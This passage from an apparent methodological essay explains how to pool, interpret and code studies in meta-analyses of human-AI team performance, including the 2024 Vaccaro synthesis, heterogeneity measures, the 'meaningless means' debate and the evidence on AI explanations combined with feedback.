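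For older two-option studies without such files, analysts can sometimes estimate RAIR and RSR from changes in accuracy, if they assume that people never abandon an answer the AI supports. They also need the accuracy of the first answers, separately for cases with correct and incorrect advice. Suppose this initial accuracy was 70% in both sets of cases, and the changes were the same as in the radiography experiment. A rise of 13.4 points after correct advice means people corrected 13.4 of every 30 wrong answers, a RAIR of 0.45. A fall of 4.8 points after wrong advice means they abandoned 4.8 of every 70 right answers, an RSR of 0.93.

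## Pooling the effects and reading the average

Once the results are on one scale, analysts can average them. The random-effects model in the invented three-study example is designed for one effect per study. But the 2024 synthesis has 370 effects from 106 experiments, or about 3.5 per experiment, so Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model. They used it again in AutoAnalysis.

### The three-level model

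The model treats each observed effect as a sum of four parts:

g = μ + u + w + e

- μ is the average true effect over all experiments.
- u is the difference between one experiment's average true effect and μ.
- w is the difference between one true effect in that experiment and the experiment's average. True effects can differ within an experiment because researchers test several versions of the AI or measure several outcomes.
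- e is sampling error.

Suppose μ is −0.23, the average synergy in the 2024 synthesis. The true effects in one experiment average 0.50, so u is 0.73. In one condition the AI explains its answers and the true effect is 0.60, so w is 0.10. The researchers happen to recruit people who do unusually well in that condition and observe 0.75, so e is 0.15.

Analysts can't observe these parts separately, but they can estimate how much each one varies. The variance of e depends mainly on the number of participants. If effects within experiments differ by more than sampling error would produce, w must vary. If the experiments' averages differ by more than w and e would produce, u must vary too. Tau-squared is the variance of u plus the variance of w.

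For synergy, the published figures imply variances of about 0.90 for u, 0.29 for w and 0.03 for e. This assumes that the published tau-squared of 1.19 covers both u and w, which the supplement doesn't state. The assumption is plausible because it gives almost the same sampling variance (0.026 to 0.030) for all four baselines, as expected from a single set of experiments.

### Several effects from one experiment

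An experiment with n equally precise effects gets a weight of

1 / [variance of u + (variance of w + variance of e) / n]

With the variances for synergy, an experiment with one effect gets a weight of 0.82 and an experiment with ten gets 1.07. The extra effects make the estimate for that experiment more precise but provide no information about other experiments, so they add little weight.

An analyst who treats all effects as independent gives an experiment with ten effects about ten times the weight of an experiment with one. Suppose one experiment finds an effect of 0.8 in each of ten conditions, and nine other experiments find one effect of −0.2 each. The simple average of the 19 effects is 0.33, a gain, but the three-level average, which accounts for effects coming from the same experiment, is −0.07, a small loss.

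Treating the effects as independent also makes the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose researchers compare five versions of an AI with one control group, with 50 people in each group. Each effect has a standard error of 0.20. If the five effects were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.20/√5 = 0.09. But if the shared control group happens to perform poorly, all five versions look better than they are, and testing a sixth version would not correct this. The correct standard error is about √(1/50 + 1/250) = 0.15.

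In the 2024 synthesis, treating all 370 synergy effects as independent would give a standard error of about √[(1.19 + 0.03)/370] = 0.057 and a confidence interval from −0.34 to −0.12. The published standard error is about 0.080, and the interval is wider, from −0.39 to −0.07.

### Robust variance estimation

The three-level model allows for similar true effects within an experiment, but its usual form treats their sampling errors as independent. A shared control group violates this assumption. Analysts could correct for this if they knew how strongly the errors were correlated, but papers seldom report enough to calculate the correlation.

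Robust variance estimation avoids the need to know the correlation, because it estimates the uncertainty from how far the observed effects fall from the average:

1. For each effect, multiply its distance from the pooled average by its weight.
2. Add up the results within each experiment, then square the sum.
3. Add the squares from all experiments and divide by the square of the total weight. The result is the variance of the pooled average.

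Adding the distances before squaring them makes errors that point the same way count for more. Suppose an experiment has three effects, each with a weight of 1 and each 0.3 above the average. Adding first gives 0.9² = 0.81, while squaring each distance first would give 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. If the distances were 0.3, −0.3 and 0, they would cancel and the experiment would contribute nothing.

This method needs many experiments because each supplies only one square. Vaccaro and colleagues also used the Knapp-Hartung adjustment, which bases the interval on a t-distribution to allow for uncertainty about the variance. It makes little difference with 106 experiments. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, recommend a version of it, especially when studies are few or differ a lot. In the invented three-study example, the interval around 0.48 runs from 0.01 to 0.94, and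 the adjustment would widen it to run from −0.44 to 1.39.

Analysts also have to decide how to group the effects. Vaccaro and colleagues grouped them by experiment, although experiments in one paper often share an interface and a research team. Grouping them by paper instead made little difference, with average synergy at −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.04) and average augmentation at 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78).

Robust variance estimation corrects the standard error, but the average still depends on the weights, which can change with the assumed dependence between effects. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, reports that attempts to correct false beliefs about science had an average effect of 0.39 under one model of this dependence and 0.48 under another.

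### How widely the true effects vary

I-squared is the percentage of the variation in observed effects that is not due to sampling error:

I-squared = tau-squared / (tau-squared + typical sampling variance)

Because I-squared is a percentage of the total variance, it can be high when the true effects barely differ. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the studies are large, with standard errors of 0.02, I-squared is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0004) = 96%, although nearly all the true effects lie within 0.2 of the average. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 and the studies have standard errors of 0.5, I-squared is only 80%, although some teams gain a great deal and others lose as much. Brini and Leung advise against labelling I-squared as low, medium or high for this reason.

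AutoAnalysis reports an I-squared of 93.8% for synergy. This would imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.62 if the typical standard error were 0.16, and 1.17 if it were 0.30.

Tau-squared does measure the spread, and its square root, tau, is the standard deviation of the true effects on the scale of g. A prediction interval combines this spread with the uncertainty about the average:

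average ± t × √(tau-squared + squared standard error of the average)

For synergy, t is about 1.98 and the interval is −0.23 ± 1.98 × √(1.19 + 0.006), or from −2.40 to 1.94. The table gives the same calculation for augmentation. The averages, tau-squared and I-squared are published figures, and the rest are calculated from them. The last two rows also assume that true effects follow a normal distribution.

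| | Human-AI synergy | Human augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Average g | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Tau-squared | 1.19 | 0.40 |
| I-squared | 97.7% | 93.8% |
| Standard deviation of true effects (tau) | 1.09 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation between experiments | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Standard deviation within an experiment | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 95% prediction interval | −2.40 to 1.94 | −0.62 to 1.90 |
| Share of true effects above zero | 42% | 84% |

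The two values of I-squared differ by only four percentage points, but tau-squared is three times as large for synergy as for augmentation. On a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a new team similar to those in the synthesis could score anywhere from 24 points below the better partner to 19 points above. About 40% of teams would score more than 5 points below the better partner, and about 25% would score more than 5 points above.

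With thousands more experiments of the same kind, the confidence interval for synergy would shrink towards a single number, while the prediction interval would stay about as wide as it is now.

For augmentation, nearly half the variance in true effects lies within experiments. The same participants, or people from the same pool, can gain quite different amounts depending on which version of the AI they use or which outcome the researchers measure.

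The observed results are a rough check on the normal distribution. Of the 315 synergy effects that Vaccaro and colleagues plotted from decision tasks measuring accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive, close to the calculated 42%. The extremes fit less well, because they flagged 11 of the 370 synergy effects as outliers, using a limit of three standard deviations and a measure of influence, and a normal distribution would put only about one effect beyond that limit. If a few extreme results inflate tau-squared, most true effects lie closer to the average than the prediction interval suggests.

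Some of the spread may also come from how analysts calculate g. Augmentation is the only one of the four comparisons that never uses the AI's own score, and it has by far the smallest tau-squared. Tau-squared is 1.19 for synergy, 2.02 for the comparison with the worse partner and 4.25 for the comparison with the AI alone. AI accuracy may really vary more than human accuracy, but some very large effects may also come from the difficulty of choosing a standard deviation for an AI with only one score.

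### The argument that such averages are meaningless

In *Meaningless Means*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) argue that many averages in behavioural science have no useful interpretation, even when they are carefully calculated. They imagine a meta-analysis of the effect of walking, which can bring someone closer to the kitchen, burn calories or take them off a cliff. Analysts could standardise all three outcomes and average them, but no one could learn what walking does from the result.

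Their main real example is a meta-analysis of nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented, such as reminders or default options. It reports an average of 0.43 across 447 effects. *Meaningless Means #1* (2022) examines the smallest and largest of the effects on food choices. The smallest, −0.24, came from moving vegetarian dishes to a separate part of a menu. The largest, 3.08, came from serving customers 50% more pasta and measuring how much they ate. The average of these two effects is 1.42, which doesn't help someone planning either change.

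Simonsohn and colleagues also argue that the average depends on which studies researchers happened to run. The average effect of reminders will be large if most studies use blatant ones and small if most use subtle ones. An earlier post on their blog, Data Colada, contrasts this with the average height of students at Berkeley, which anyone can estimate from a random sample. Researchers can't draw a random sample of all possible reminders.

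Medical statistics has a similar problem. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) points out that the random-effects model treats studies as random draws from "a population of potential studies", which the model's inventors never defined. A clinician needs the average outcome in a population of patients, which may be quite different from an average over possible studies.

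Measuring heterogeneity does not show whether an average is meaningful. In a reply to their critics, the three bloggers imagine three structures, one 2 storeys high, one 2 metres high and one twice as tall as the singer Taylor Swift. Their average height is "2" with no variation, but it is meaningless because the units differ. The heights of a family's members in inches vary, but their average makes sense. Tau-squared can show that effects differ, but analysts have to read the studies to judge whether the effects measure the same thing.

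### What an average can still do

In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues defend averaging. Their own reanalysis of the nudge data gave an average of only 0.04. They agree that pooling such different nudges is not good practice, but argue that the average still gives the expected effect of a nudge picked at random from the literature. This could help a government decide whether to use more nudges in general. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the average is meaningless by itself when the effects vary widely in the same model. In Maier and colleagues' model, the standard deviation of the effects is about 0.3, and they report that 21.5% of the effects exceed 0.3.

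Maier and colleagues also argue that an average can improve estimates from small studies. One study in the nudge collection found that bedtime reminders had an effect of 1.18 on sleep, but in a subgroup of only 20 teenagers. Large effects in small samples are often partly luck, so Maier and colleagues move the estimate towards the average for reminders and similar nudges, which lowers it to 0.07.

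*Meaningless Means #2* (2022), by Simonsohn and colleagues, criticised DellaVigna and Linos's meta-analysis of nudges. DellaVigna and Linos accept much of the criticism but defend averages as a summary of what researchers read and partly believe. Researchers asked to predict the effect of nudges gave figures close to the average in published studies. Trials run with government agencies had much smaller effects, about 1.5 percentage points on average. DellaVigna and Linos could show that expectations were too high only because they had an average for each group of studies. They also argue that averages work best on narrow topics, where the treatments and outcomes are similar.

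An average near or below zero across many varied studies also counts against the claim that a treatment generally works, even if it does not predict any single result. The overall average can be a starting point for studying moderators, because analysts who want to know why effects differ need averages for groups of studies.

### Do human-AI teams do worse on average?

The average synergy of −0.23 is easier to interpret than the average effect of walking because its sign means the same thing in every experiment. Its size is harder to interpret because the average combines measures of accuracy, speed and quality.

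The better partner is the person in some experiments and the AI in others, so the average also mixes answers to two questions, whether a capable person gains from having an AI and whether a capable AI gains from having a person. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) warns that an average of estimates of different quantities answers neither question. A manager who already knows which partner is better needs only one of the two answers.

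The average depends strongly on which studies researchers happened to run. Decision tasks, which dominate the 2024 synthesis, had an average synergy of −0.27, while creation tasks averaged 0.19. If researchers had run equal numbers of each, the average would have been about −0.04. There is no correct mix, because nobody has defined the population of human-AI tasks that the experiments should represent. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments may not resemble how people use AI outside the laboratory.

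Giving large experiments more weight does not help either. With a tau-squared of 1.19, an experiment with a standard error of 0.1 gets only 7% more weight than one with a standard error of 0.3, although the more precise experiment would need about nine times as many participants. The pooled effect is therefore close to a plain average of whatever experiments exist.

Maier and colleagues' argument about small studies also has little force here, because true synergy varies so much that the average provides almost no information about a particular team. Suppose a new experiment finds a synergy of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.20. The best estimate is 0.96, which gives the new result a weight of 1.19/(1.19 + 0.04) = 97% and the average of −0.23 a weight of 3%. The estimate for reminders shrank so much because the spread in that group was small (a tau of 0.12) and the sleep study was tiny.

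The average holds up as a description of the literature. In the 2024 synthesis, it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single effect, experiment or paper was left out. The average in AutoAnalysis was less stable. It rose from −0.35 to −0.20 without the 8 of 54 synergy experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues identified as outliers, but remained clearly below zero.

The average also counts against the belief that a human and an AI together should do better than either alone, which most people hold, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. The experiments show that researchers cannot take this for granted, even when they design the collaboration themselves. A single reliable counterexample would refute the claim that teams always do better. The average and the 58% of true effects below zero also refute the weaker claim that teams usually do better, at least for the kinds of team in the synthesis.

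"Human-AI teams do worse on average" is therefore a fair summary of these experiments if we add "than the better partner alone". It does not mean that nearly all teams do worse, since many did better than both partners. Vaccaro and colleagues go too far when they write that it would have been better to use a human or an AI alone than the systems studied, because that is true of the collection as a whole but not of every team.

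### Reporting the result

A reader should not have to calculate the prediction interval from a supplement. A report should give it next to the average, along with tau and the share of effects above zero or above some useful minimum. I-squared can stay in a table. The report should also describe the experiments in enough detail for readers to judge whether their own case is similar, and say which decisions the average can't settle. For synergy in the 2024 synthesis, this could read:

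In 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, human-AI teams scored on average 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the human or the AI working alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). True effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they follow a normal distribution, the effect in a new, similar experiment would probably fall between −2.40 and 1.94, and about 42% of true effects would be positive. Most of the effects come from decision tasks in which a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final choice. The experiments are not a random sample of tasks or workplaces. The average does not predict whether a particular team will outperform its better member or show how teams would perform if the work were divided differently.

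## Coding study features and testing what explains the differences

When true effects vary as widely as they do in the 2024 synthesis, analysts want to know which kinds of study produced the good results. They first code the studies by turning each paper's description of its task, AI and participants into a fixed set of labels. A codebook defines the labels, and a vague definition can hide a real difference between studies or create a false one.

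### Writing the codebook

For the 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues coded each of the 370 effects separately, because one experiment can test an AI both with and without an explanation. Their codebook gives each feature a short definition and a list of permitted values. They registered most of the features in advance, but not the form of the answer, whether participants saw the AI's confidence, or whether the human or the AI did better alone.

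The codebook settles some unclear cases. If participants saw both a picture and a text, for example, the effect gets both labels and goes into a group called "multiple". But the entry for explanations says only that participants received an explanation of the model's output, and coders could disagree about whether a confidence score is one. A fuller entry might read:

- Explanation: information about why the AI gave this answer in this case.
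- Counts: highlighted words, similar past cases, or the rule that the AI applied.
- Does not count: a confidence score, or the AI's overall accuracy.
- If the paper does not describe the screen that participants saw: "not reported".

A "not reported" label keeps missing information from being counted as the absence of a feature. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger and colleagues recoded the same 370 effects for features that might help people learn. For 141 of them, they found no information on whether participants earned more for better performance. Coding these as "no incentive" would have mixed them with the 88 effects known to have no incentive.

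### Checking the codes

Two people should code each study independently and compare their answers to find unclear definitions. Six members of Berger's team shared the work, two of them coded every condition, and Berger settled the disagreements. The 2024 paper doesn't mention a second coder, and neither paper reports how often coders agreed.

The percentage of agreement can be misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two coders sort 100 effects into creation and decision tasks. They agree on 6 creation tasks and 86 decision tasks, and disagree on the other 8, with each coder calling 4 of them creation. They agree 92% of the time. But each coder uses "creation" for 10% of the effects, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

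kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each coder had used the two labels for 40% and 60% of the effects, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.83. In the first case, the coders agree on only 6 of the 14 effects that either of them called creation, so they should rewrite the definition and start again.

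Analysts can also check the totals against each other. The supplement to the 2024 synthesis lists 235 effects from experts and 164 from crowdworkers. These add up to 399, but there are only 370 effects in total, so at least 29 would have to come from crowdworkers who were also experts. The 235 expert effects also have a wider confidence interval than the 135 non-expert effects, though the larger group usually has the narrower one. Swapping the expert and non-expert counts would explain both oddities. In AutoAnalysis, AI agents assign the codes, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits of the agents' work.

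### What counts as a creation task

The best-known code in the 2024 synthesis divides the effects into 336 from decision tasks and 34 from creation tasks. A separate feature records the form of the answer, but its "open response" category also contains 34 effects, with practically the same average. The codebook defines a creation task as one with an open response, so the two features provide only one piece of evidence about creation. The form of the answer is more informative about decision tasks, which it divides into three groups.

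| Task type and form of answer | Effects | Synergy: g (95% confidence interval) | Team compared with AI alone: g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, two options | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | −0.17 |
| Decision, several categories | 180 | 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) | 0.87 |
| Decision, a number | 24 | −0.81 (−1.20 to −0.43) | −0.77 |
| Creation, open response | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 1.06 |

Relative to the better partner, teams that chose among several categories did about as well as teams in creation tasks. The losses come from yes-or-no decisions and numerical estimates, so it is too broad to say that AI teams do badly at "decisions". One possible reason for the pattern is that the AI alone was a weaker competitor in the two groups with positive averages (last column).

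The creation group is also mixed. It includes translating computer code, which either works or does not, and summarising posts, which people rate for quality. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that teams do better at creation because these tasks contain routine parts that the AI can take over, like boilerplate text or the details of an image. If so, a better coding scheme would record whether one partner can do parts of the work separately, which is likely true of some decision tasks but not of some short creation tasks.

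Dividing studies into finer categories soon leaves too few in each. Four forms of answer, five kinds of data, three types of AI and the presence or absence of an explanation make 120 combinations, more than the 106 experiments in the synthesis. Analysts can test only a few distinctions, so they should choose the ones they have theoretical reasons to expect will matter.

### Meta-regression and the result for creation tasks

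Meta-regression adds a feature to the model that analysts use for the average. For task type, the three-level model becomes

g = b₀ + b₁x + u + w + e

where x is 0 for a decision task and 1 for a creation task. The average for decision tasks is b₀, and b₁ is how much higher the average is for creation tasks. As before, u and w are the differences between and within experiments that remain, and e is sampling error. In the 2024 synthesis b₀ is −0.27 and b₁ is 0.46, so the average for creation tasks is 0.19.

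Creation tasks had better results than decision tasks (b₁ = 0.46, p = 0.006). The F statistic of 7.84 implies a standard error of 0.46/√7.84 = 0.16, so the difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.8. It is unclear whether teams in creation tasks beat the better partner, because their average of 0.19 has an interval from −0.09 to 0.48 (p = 0.18), which includes a small loss.

The abstract reports "significantly greater gains in tasks that involved creating content", but the body of the paper states that the gain itself was not significant. It would be more accurate to say that creation tasks avoided the losses seen in decision tasks and may have produced a gain. The paper attributes the lack of significance to the small number of effects. That may be right, but a small sample is also more likely to give a positive average by luck. AutoAnalysis, by Vaccaro and colleagues,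 includes newer studies and does not report a difference in synergy between the two types of task in its text.

### Many tests and overlapping features

The significant difference between task types also comes from one of many tests. Vaccaro and colleagues tested 12 features for both synergy and augmentation, which makes 24 tests. If no feature mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.002. The p-values for type of data and for which partner was better are well below this threshold, but those for task type (0.006), year (0.015) and type of AI (0.026) are above it.

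This correction is strict, particularly when some tests overlap, and task type was one of the registered features. But even if we count only the nine registered tests of synergy, the threshold is 0.0056, and the p-value for task type is just above it. I would treat task type as a promising lead. For AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues made no correction and call the differences between groups descriptive.

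When two study features occur together, a small p-value cannot show which one explains a difference in results. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared people working alone with people who had an AI with explanations. They found a gain of 0.72 for text and 0.01 for data in tables, a difference with p < 0.0001. But seven of the eight comparisons with tabular data asked participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The eighth asked them to predict people's incomes and found a gain of 0.78, slightly above the average for text. The low average for tables may therefore be due to the data format or to the difficulty of predicting crime with AI help, and these studies cannot separate the two explanations.

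A study feature can look like a moderator only because it is correlated with another feature. Suppose the synergy in 40 experiments depends only on the type of data and is 0.1 for images and −0.6 for tables. If researchers use deep learning in 18 of the 20 image experiments and shallow models in 18 of the 20 table experiments, the type of model will appear to affect synergy even though it has no effect.

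- The average for deep learning is (18 × 0.1 + 2 × −0.6) / 20 = 0.03.
- The average for shallow models is (2 × 0.1 + 18 × −0.6) / 20 = −0.53.

In the invented example, deep learning seems to add 0.56, although the type of AI has no effect. The gap between deep learning and shallow models in the 2024 synthesis is nearly the same size, at 0.57. A regression with both features could correct the result in the example, but it would depend heavily on the four experiments that combine the features in unusual ways. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a separate regression for each feature in both syntheses. They expect some features to matter only in combination, but had too few studies in 2024 to test this.

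A meta-analysis cannot test the effect of a feature that is the same in every study. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effects came from artificial settings in which people did a single task. A regression on these data therefore cannot show whether AI helps more in routine practice, or when people have to handle several tasks at once.

Even a perfectly measured association between a study feature and the result would not show that changing the feature changes the result, because researchers chose each study's features for their own reasons. In Nature Human Behaviour's published review file, a referee asked for a correlational analysis of which factors are associated with good teamwork, and noted that an experiment could then isolate those factors and test their causal effects. The authors added the analysis and removed their experiments, which had tested something else.

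### Division of labour

Only three experiments in the 2024 synthesis divided the work between human and AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, compared with −0.24 for the rest. The difference of 0.46 is as large as the one between creation and decision tasks, but it is not statistically significant because the estimate from three experiments is so uncertain.

Vaccaro and colleagues list division of labour among the features that were not significant, but later include it in "the significant and less researched moderators we identified". The later passage is wrong about the statistics, but the difference is large and uncertain, so more research on it is still reasonable.

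The three experiments also have little in common. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI then used to assess a patient. These assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. Combining a person and an AI also worked better than either alone in the experiment where an AI passed some images to a person, but not in the one where people edited an AI's summaries. Editing a draft is not very different from revising an AI's recommendation, which counts as ordinary advice in the codebook. A stricter coder could exclude the summary experiment, which would raise the average.

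In AutoAnalysis, studies with some division of labour had greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031). The synergy result would not remain significant after correction for even two tests, but it is in the same direction as the 2024 estimate, which came from a mostly different set of studies.

Experiments that compare several arrangements of people and AI on the same task are better evidence than a comparison of unrelated studies. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, in which teams checked whether results in quantitative social science could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by an AI, but not better than teams without AI.

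### Do explanations help?

Researchers have studied AI explanations far more than division of labour. An AI might highlight the words that made it classify a review as fake, or show similar reviews. In theory, these explanations let people see when the AI's reasoning is poor and reject its advice.

Schemmer and colleagues compared people who had an AI's predictions and explanations with people who had only its predictions. They started with 393 records and kept only classification experiments that measured accuracy and used separate groups of participants, which left eleven comparisons from six papers. The average benefit of adding explanations was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The prediction interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so a new study could find that explanations help considerably or that they do harm.

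The abstract also reports a positive effect of explainable AI on performance, but this comes from a different comparison, in which people with an AI and explanations outscored people with no AI by 0.59. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this gain could come entirely from the AI's predictions.

They also counted confidence scores as explanations, while the 2024 synthesis codes the two separately. Two of the eleven comparisons, which carry a fifth of the total weight, tested only confidence scores. Both found almost no effect, so leaving them out would raise the average only to about 0.09. The difference in definitions could matter more in a collection with more studies of confidence scores.

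The 2024 synthesis also found little difference between studies with and without AI explanations. Average synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, and average augmentation was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations. But two years later, AutoAnalysis found greater augmentation in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

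These results are less contradictory than they look, because the syntheses make different comparisons. Schemmer and colleagues compared groups within the same experiment, with the same task and AI. A meta-regression also compares different experiments. Suppose one experiment has a hard task and finds a synergy of −0.6 without explanations and −0.5 with them, while another has an easier task, tests no explanations and finds a synergy of 0.4. The simple average is −0.1 without explanations and −0.5 with them. Explanations then appear to reduce synergy, although they increased it slightly in the only experiment that tested them. The three-level model reduces this problem but does not remove it. Analysts can estimate the two comparisons separately, and the comparison within experiments is more trustworthy.

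Other differences between the studies in AutoAnalysis could explain the result. For example, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so if researchers gave explanations to professionals more often, explanations would seem to help even if they did nothing. The AI systems also differ, but a chatbot that writes a paragraph of reasons gets the same code as a model that highlights five words.

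The main difficulty may be that different kinds of explanation are coded under the single label "explanation". *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews only saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests a more useful distinction, between explanations that tell people something they do not already know and those that do not. In one of the two experiments it reanalyses, all three kinds of explanation improved people's ability to detect deceptive texts. In the other, people judging whether texts were positive or negative improved little, but the explanations contained hardly any information that they lacked. If only some explanations are informative, the average effect could be near zero even though a study like *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024)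 reports a benefit.

### Explanations combined with feedback

Berger and colleagues proposed that explanations help only if people can learn when to believe them. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. If people see the correct outcome after each case, they may notice which kinds of explanation accompany wrong answers.

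Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis gave such feedback, according to Berger and colleagues. They compared these papers with the rest by averaging many models. Some models assume that feedback matters, others assume that it does not, and some allow for publication bias. They report Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. A Bayes factor of 1 favors neither possibility. If both seemed equally likely beforehand, a factor of 21 raises the probability of an effect to 21/22, or 95%.

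The preprint of May 2026 gives these estimates. The numbers of effects in the last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Studies | Effects | Synergy: g (95% credible interval) | Bayes factor for an effect other than zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 1.4 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.9 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 17.1 |
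| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 4.0 |
| Neither | 124 | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | 0.5 |
| Feedback, no explanations | 74 | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | 0.4 |

Among studies with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it. The 95% credible interval was 0 to 0.94, which means the true difference has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the models and their starting assumptions. The Bayes factor for a difference was 21 among these studies. It was 0.59 among studies without explanations, which slightly favours no difference, and 2.36 for all studies together, which is weak evidence for a difference.

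The loss with explanations alone is the best-supported figure. The gain of 0.30 is much less certain, since its interval includes a moderate loss and it is based on 24 effects from a handful of papers. If the combination matters, synergy among studies with feedback should also be higher with explanations (0.30) than without them (−0.02). Those two intervals overlap widely. Berger and colleagues analysed studies with and without explanations separately, and the preprint does not report a direct test of whether feedback matters more when explanations are present.

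The counts also need checking. The preprint has 148 + 24 = 172 effects with explanations, but the 2024 synthesis has 142, and Berger and colleagues say they used its codes. The text gives 10 papers and 98 effects with feedback, but a table in the supplement lists 11 papers and 137 effects. That table also lists 65 effects with both feedback and explanations, not 24. The public data and code should show which effects went into each model. Until someone reconciles the counts, the 0.30 is too uncertain to quote with confidence.

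Berger and colleagues looked for other explanations of the pattern by adding each feature from the 2024 synthesis to the model alongside feedback, one at a time. The direction of the results did not change. They also examined three studies with data for individual trials. Participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

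The review file for the 2024 synthesis offers some independent support for the role of feedback, but not for the combination of feedback and explanations. The file predates this reanalysis and lists five papers as examples of clear synergy. Four of them appear in Berger and colleagues' table of studies with feedback, but three of those four gave no explanations.

None of the 74 papers compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so the finding depends entirely on differences between studies. Researchers who give feedback may also choose more suitable tasks or motivate people better. The preprint states that explanations increase synergy "only when" people can use feedback to check the AI's reliability. The final paper, published in PNAS in October 2026, uses the slightly more cautious "mainly when", as quoted in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated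 factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026).

*Tell me more, tell me more* tested part of the idea in a randomised experiment. In it, 573 people matched Google Street View pictures to cities and received feedback from an AI, with or without explanations. Explanations improved performance, and people who knew less at the start also learned more. This supports the view that explanations are useful to people who get feedback. To find out whether explanations are useless or harmful without feedback, researchers would have to vary both.

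## Relative human and AI accuracy as an explanation of team performance

Vaccaro and colleagues tested 12 features in 2024 and found that synergy was most strongly associated with whether the human or the AI did better alone. Teams outperformed both partners when the human did better alone, but did worse than the AI when the AI did better alone. This could mean that skilled people know when to take advice, but the same pattern can appear if everyone treats advice the same way.

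### The finding in both syntheses

The table gives the average effects in the 2024 synthesis for each kind of team.

| Better alone | Effects | Team compared with the better partner: g (95% confidence interval) | Compared with the human: g | Compared with the AI: g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| AI | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 | −0.53 |

When the human is the better partner, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison. The estimates of 0.46 and 0.40 differ only because they come from two regressions that each also include the studies where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each group of studies. In those models, synergy and augmentation were both 0.39 where the human was better, and synergy was −0.53 where the AI was better.

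The figures 0.46 and −0.54 also use different baselines, the human alone for the first and the AI alone for the second. The result is less surprising when the baseline stays the same. An AI helps people more when it is better than they are (0.74 against 0.40). People improve on the AI's performance when they are better at the task (2.20) and lower it when they are worse (−0.53).

Whether the human or the AI is better alone does not determine how a particular team will perform. Tau-squared for synergy was 1.25 where the AI was better, slightly higher than for all the studies together, and about 0.49 where the human was better. If the true effects in each group follow a normal distribution, about 32% of teams would beat both partners where the AI was better, and about 71% where the human was better.

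In AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found greater augmentation where the AI outperformed people (p = 0.007). The AI's advantage was concentrated in decision tasks, while the two performed similarly in creation tasks. Task type and relative performance are therefore correlated, and regressions that test each one alone cannot separate their effects. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report in the text whether synergy was again positive where one side was stronger and negative where the other was, so the newer studies support only part of the 2024 finding.

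### Do better performers judge advice better?

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform an AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which human-AI teams showed synergy when classifying birds, a task people did better than the AI, but not when detecting fake reviews. The explanation is plausible, because someone who can tell two woodpeckers apart can see when the AI has confused them, while someone who cannot spot a fake review has little basis for overruling the AI.

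To test this explanation, it helps to work out what would happen if people's use of advice did not depend on their skill. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. Let c be the share of cases that both partners get right alone, a the share that only the human gets right, and b the share that only the AI gets right. The human's accuracy is then c + a and the AI's is c + b. The team gets all of c, the part of a where the person resists wrong advice (RSR), and the part of b where the person accepts correct advice (RAIR):

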